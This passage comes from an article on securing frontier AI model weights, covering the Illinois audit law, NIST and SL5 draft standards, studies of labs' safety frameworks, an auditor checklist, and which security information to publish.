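Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes as a first in the United States. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must assess the lab's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. But the audit covers the security practices that the lab chose to describe in its framework. A lab that commits only to "appropriate security" could satisfy the audit with almost any catalogue. An auditor can check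 a more specific commitment, such as a named owner and a yearly test for every entry that could lead to the loss of weights.

Section 1513 of the defence authorization act directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks including insiders, supply chains, tampering and theft. This matters to a lab mainly if it supplies the Pentagon, in which case it should look for the actual requirements in its contracts.

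NIST may offer a more useful list of threats. In August 2026, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) reported that the agency had released the first public draft of SP 800-239, which analyses threats and security gaps in AI data centres. A lab could already compare the draft with its own entries for buildings, networks and hardware.

### What outsiders know about labs' security

Outsiders mostly see what AI labs promise. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most risk management is still voluntary.

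Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have reached 54 percent, and much of the shortfall is therefore avoidable.

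These scores cover risk management as a whole, so a low score doesn't show that a lab's weights are easy to steal. Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, and a lab might protect its weights well but publish little about how. Anthropic has also replaced its framework since the assessment. Still, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. If the companies' catalogues have the same faults, nobody is checking the entries or looking for missing ones.

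Only estimates of the labs' actual security levels are available. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, while a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much further behind. She co-leads a group that works with the labs on security, so she is better informed than most, but she presented this as her own estimate and said that no public source confirmed it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the companies at roughly SL3 without explaining the basis for that estimate.

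The public evidence is mixed even for a single company. According to the essay, Anthropic has reported letting only approved programs run on some systems, which is an SL4 measure. Anthropic also limits outgoing bandwidth, but it does so through the network, while SL4 requires hardware limits. In April 2026, unauthorised people reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access. As far as the essay reports, they used the model but didn't copy its weights, so the incident is better evidence about contractors' logins than about weight storage.

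A single level for a whole lab hides such differences. An attacker needs only one route, so a lab with SL4 controls on its storage and SL2 controls on its contractors can't average the two and claim SL3 security. An auditor should ask for the level of each asset and the weakest entry behind it.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, led by Thiergart and Philip Reiner, wants American labs to be able to reach SL5, RAND's highest security level, within a few years. Current best practice falls short of that level, according to the project's page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* (Institute for Security and Technology). In March 2026, the group published the first draft of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Security staff from several labs contributed but, per the acknowledgments, don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

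The draft is an "overlay" on NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53. NIST leaves blanks in many controls for each organisation to fill in. The overlay keeps NIST's text, fills some of the blanks and adds guidance. Thiergart and colleagues chose this format because high-security organisations already use NIST's controls and because it makes SL5's additions easy to see.

| NIST control | What NIST leaves open | What the SL5 draft adds |
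|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Which actions need two people | Emphasis on actions that involve protected models or their keys; for weights, one of the two must have the highest clearance |
| PS-3, screening | How often to repeat it | From every 18 months for the lowest staff tier to every 13 months for the highest |
| PE-2(3), unescorted access | Who may enter alone | Nobody; even people with the highest clearance must be in pairs |
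| AC-4, information flow | Which rules apply | All outside data wait in a separate area until they pass screening |

The clearances are the company's own and run from SenL-1 for ordinary staff to SenL-5 for people with custody of the weights. The draft also keeps the weights in "enclaves", isolated systems in a single building with a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth. Anything too large for that limit has to leave on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

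A lab can't use the draft as a complete list of controls. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and security features in chips. It omits NIST's controls for staff who leave or change roles, as well as measures specifically against misaligned AI, although it counts misaligned models as insiders. It also allows a lab's own chief security officer or site manager to accredit a secure facility, so an auditor shouldn't treat that accreditation as independent.

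Its format is useful well below SL5, though. A lab can add a NIST control number to each catalogue entry and write its own value beside it, such as "PS-4: revoke access to weights within one hour after termination". An auditor who has never worked at an AI lab will recognise the control and can check whether the lab meets the one-hour limit.

### A checklist for auditors

Britain's National Protective Security Authority has a template for insider-risk groups in which the group keeps a risk register, a senior manager signs off the proposed measures, and each measure has an owner. The checklist below applies similar ideas to individual catalogue entries.

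| Check | What to ask for | When the entry fails |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named person who can change the system | The owner is a department, or has left |
| Control | A record of a test, with its date and result | The only evidence is a policy document |
| Date | The last review and the next one | The weights have moved or a control has failed since the last review |
| Exclusion | A reason that fits this asset | The reason is "not applicable" |
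| Accepted risk | A senior signature with an expiry date | The person who should fix the weakness accepted it |
| Score | The old score and the reason for any change | The score fell just before the audit, but no control changed |

The auditor should choose which entries to examine. It is sensible to include every entry that could lead to the loss of frontier weights, plus a random sample of the rest. Totals can mislead, because a lab that has closed 380 of 400 entries can report that 95 percent are closed even if all 20 open ones concern the weights.

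An auditor can use the entry on forgotten checkpoints to test a lab's claim that its weekly search now includes the research clusters. The auditor first asks the owner to show the last result, then puts a harmless dummy file, labelled like a checkpoint, on a research cluster without telling the people who run the search. If nobody has found it after a week, the control fails, however good the written procedure is.

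Auditors should be equally sceptical of exclusions. A team may reasonably exclude coercion from its entries for the software that schedules training runs because it covers that software's administrators under "research staff". The auditor should then check the entries for research staff. If coercion is missing there too, the team has left it out of both sets of entries on the assumption that the other set covered it.

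### Keeping entries secret or publishing a summary

A complete catalogue would be worth stealing because the column on where each control fails lists which clusters nobody searches and which contractor keeps readable copies. Staff may also write less frankly if they expect journalists or a competitor's lawyers to read their entries.

Illinois law reflects much of this argument. A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Unredacted audit reports held by the state are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

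But complete secrecy leaves outsiders guessing, as described above, and makes it easy to weaken a commitment quietly. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker over time, and argue that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. A summary, however, can turn into advertising. Illinois prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a large developer's compliance with its framework, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

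A good test for whether to disclose a piece of information is whether security would hold if a thief knew it. Two-person authorisation passes because it works even when everyone knows about it, whereas a cluster doesn't stay safe for long once people know that it goes unsearched.

| Information | Publish? |
|---|---|
| Which attackers the lab intends to stop, for each type of asset | Yes |
| Which source lists the catalogue uses, and the date of the last full review | Yes |
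| Controls that work even if an attacker knows about them | Yes |
| The number of overdue entries | Yes, perhaps a few months late |
| A weakness and how the lab fixed it | After the fix, if no other lab or supplier is still exposed |
| Open weaknesses, locations of weights, names of people who can export them | No; show them only to auditors, on site |

When a developer redacts a document that the Illinois act requires it to publish, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. A lab can prepare by marking each catalogue entry as public, restricted or secret when it writes the entry, and recording the reason and a date for reviewing the marking.
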